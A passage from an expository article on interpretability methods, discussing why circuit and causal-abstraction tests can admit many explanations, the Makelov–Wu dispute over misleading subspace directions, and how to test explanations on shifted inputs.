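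The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms.

These totals overstate the disagreement because they count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from some random noise, so there are few ways to rule out an explanation. The circuits were run with the rest of the network removed, which can distort what they do. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss.

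Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect leveled off after four gates. A harder task can still leave many explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

One response is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to justify what it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. They also take seriously the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation of its behavior on a given input distribution. The XOR results don't refute this, since a unique ideal explanation could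 exist even if these tests can't identify it.

### How much freedom to give the search

Many searches use a one-to-one function, called an alignment map, to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of the coordinates between two runs, translates the result back into activations and lets the network continue. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map is unrestricted, this test can't rule out any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any such algorithm, some map makes the two match perfectly. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations, and that a layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

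The first of these assumptions matters because, if every input produces its own pattern of activations, the map can in effect identify the input and compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself. After the swap, it can set the activations to ones that produce the output the algorithm predicts. Such a map could make a network that works by deletion appear to keep a running count, because the map would be doing the counting.

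Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using language models with random weights. Their maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on indirect object identification, meaning that every swap changed the output as the algorithm predicts. The models had learned nothing, so the score couldn't be evidence of a learned algorithm.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which can't perform calculations like these. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always, so a linear search could miss a count that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

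A random network can at least serve as a control. If the same kind of map scores 95 percent on both the trained network and a random one, the score is little evidence of what training produced. If it scores only 10 percent on the random network, the map alone can't account for the trained network's score. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, which suggests such comparisons can be informative.

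Testing the map on held-out pairs of inputs also helps, because it exposes a map that has memorized the pairs used to fit it. But a map that has learned to count will also succeed on new strings, so this test won't expose it.

### The dispute over misleading directions

Even a linear search for a single direction can go wrong, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their toy network copies a number x to its output by way of three hidden values:

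h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, output = 2·h2 + h3.

Only h3 carries x to the output. Suppose we copy activity from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The intervention changes the output by switching on h2, which is 0 in every normal run, yet the result is exactly what we would expect if that direction carried x. This happens because the direction combines h1, which varies with x but doesn't affect the output, with h2, which does affect it.

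Copying the direction gives the predicted output for every pair of numbers, so neither held-out data nor a distribution shift would reveal the mistake. Repeating the experiment with a further intervention that holds h2 at 0 would reveal it. The output then stays at 1, whereas copying h3 under the same condition still gives 5.

Makelov and colleagues report similar directions in GPT-2, including one that seemed to encode the position of a name in a layer that earlier research had found unimportant. They test a direction by removing the part of it that can't affect later computation and repeating the intervention with the rest. If most of the effect disappears, they call the direction illusory.

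*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this test can reject the right answer. In the toy network, raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the h3 direction has a part with no effect. With that part removed, the intervention gives 1.8 instead of 5. The same procedure gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which therefore looks better.

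Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to full length, and they expect this to make the h3 direction look even worse. In this example, rescaling makes it look better, because both directions then give 5 and the test flags neither. The objection still holds in a different form, because the test can't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling.

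The GPT-2 evidence is also weaker than it first appears. In the kind of layer where Makelov and colleagues found their misleading direction, interventions produced the predicted name at most 4.2 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues relied on the average change in the gap between the two names' scores, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. Both teams had more success with the activations that pass from one layer to the next. Wu and colleagues found a direction there that produced the predicted name about 70 percent of the time, and Makelov and colleagues supported a direction of this kind with additional tests.

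Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on factual recall, in which they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may carry only the source's answer, which would reveal nothing interesting about how the network recalls facts. They recommend fitting directions to many examples and testing them on different ones.

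The teams agree that directions like the one in the toy network are probably common, but Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks really represent information, and note that a network can have more than one valid description. For example, x − x + x equals x, and either positive term could count as the copy that reaches the output. Méloux and colleagues think that stating an explanation's goal resolves the dispute. That works for someone who only wants to control the output, because the misleading direction allows that. But the claim that h2 carries x is still wrong as an account of the mechanism, because it is false in every normal run.

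### Repeating internal tests on shifted inputs

Suppose a researcher runs interventions on a network using strings of up to 10 symbols and finds what looks like a running count. The researcher then repeats the interventions on strings of 50 symbols, keeping the alignment map fixed. The table gives the results for four possible networks, assuming that the map finds a count only where the network uses one.

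| What the network does | Outputs on long strings | Interventions on short strings | Interventions on long strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always counts | As predicted | As predicted | As predicted |
| Always deletes | As predicted | Not as predicted | Not as predicted |
| Counts on short strings and guesses on long ones | Not as predicted | As predicted | Not as predicted |
| Counts on short strings and deletes on long ones | As predicted | As predicted | Not as predicted |

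A network that switches from counting to deleting gets every answer right and passes the internal test on familiar strings, so detecting the switch requires intervening on the network while it processes shifted inputs.

A failure on long strings could also mean that the network still counts but stores large counts somewhere else. To check, the researcher can fit a new linear map to half of the long strings and test it on the other half. If the new map recovers the count, the original explanation was right about the algorithm but wrong about the location. If it doesn't, the network may have stopped counting or may store large counts in a way that no linear map can read.

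Backup copies cause a similar problem. If a network stores the count twice and can use either copy, changing one may not affect the output even though the network counts. Changing both would show whether the network uses the count, but the researcher first has to find the second copy.

Some ambiguities would remain even if researchers could run every possible test. The number of unmatched "(" so far equals the number of ")" needed to complete the string, until the count falls below 0. Both descriptions of a network that stores this number predict the same behavior under every intervention. Unlike counting and deleting, they refer to the same value, so choosing between them adds nothing to an account of the network's steps.
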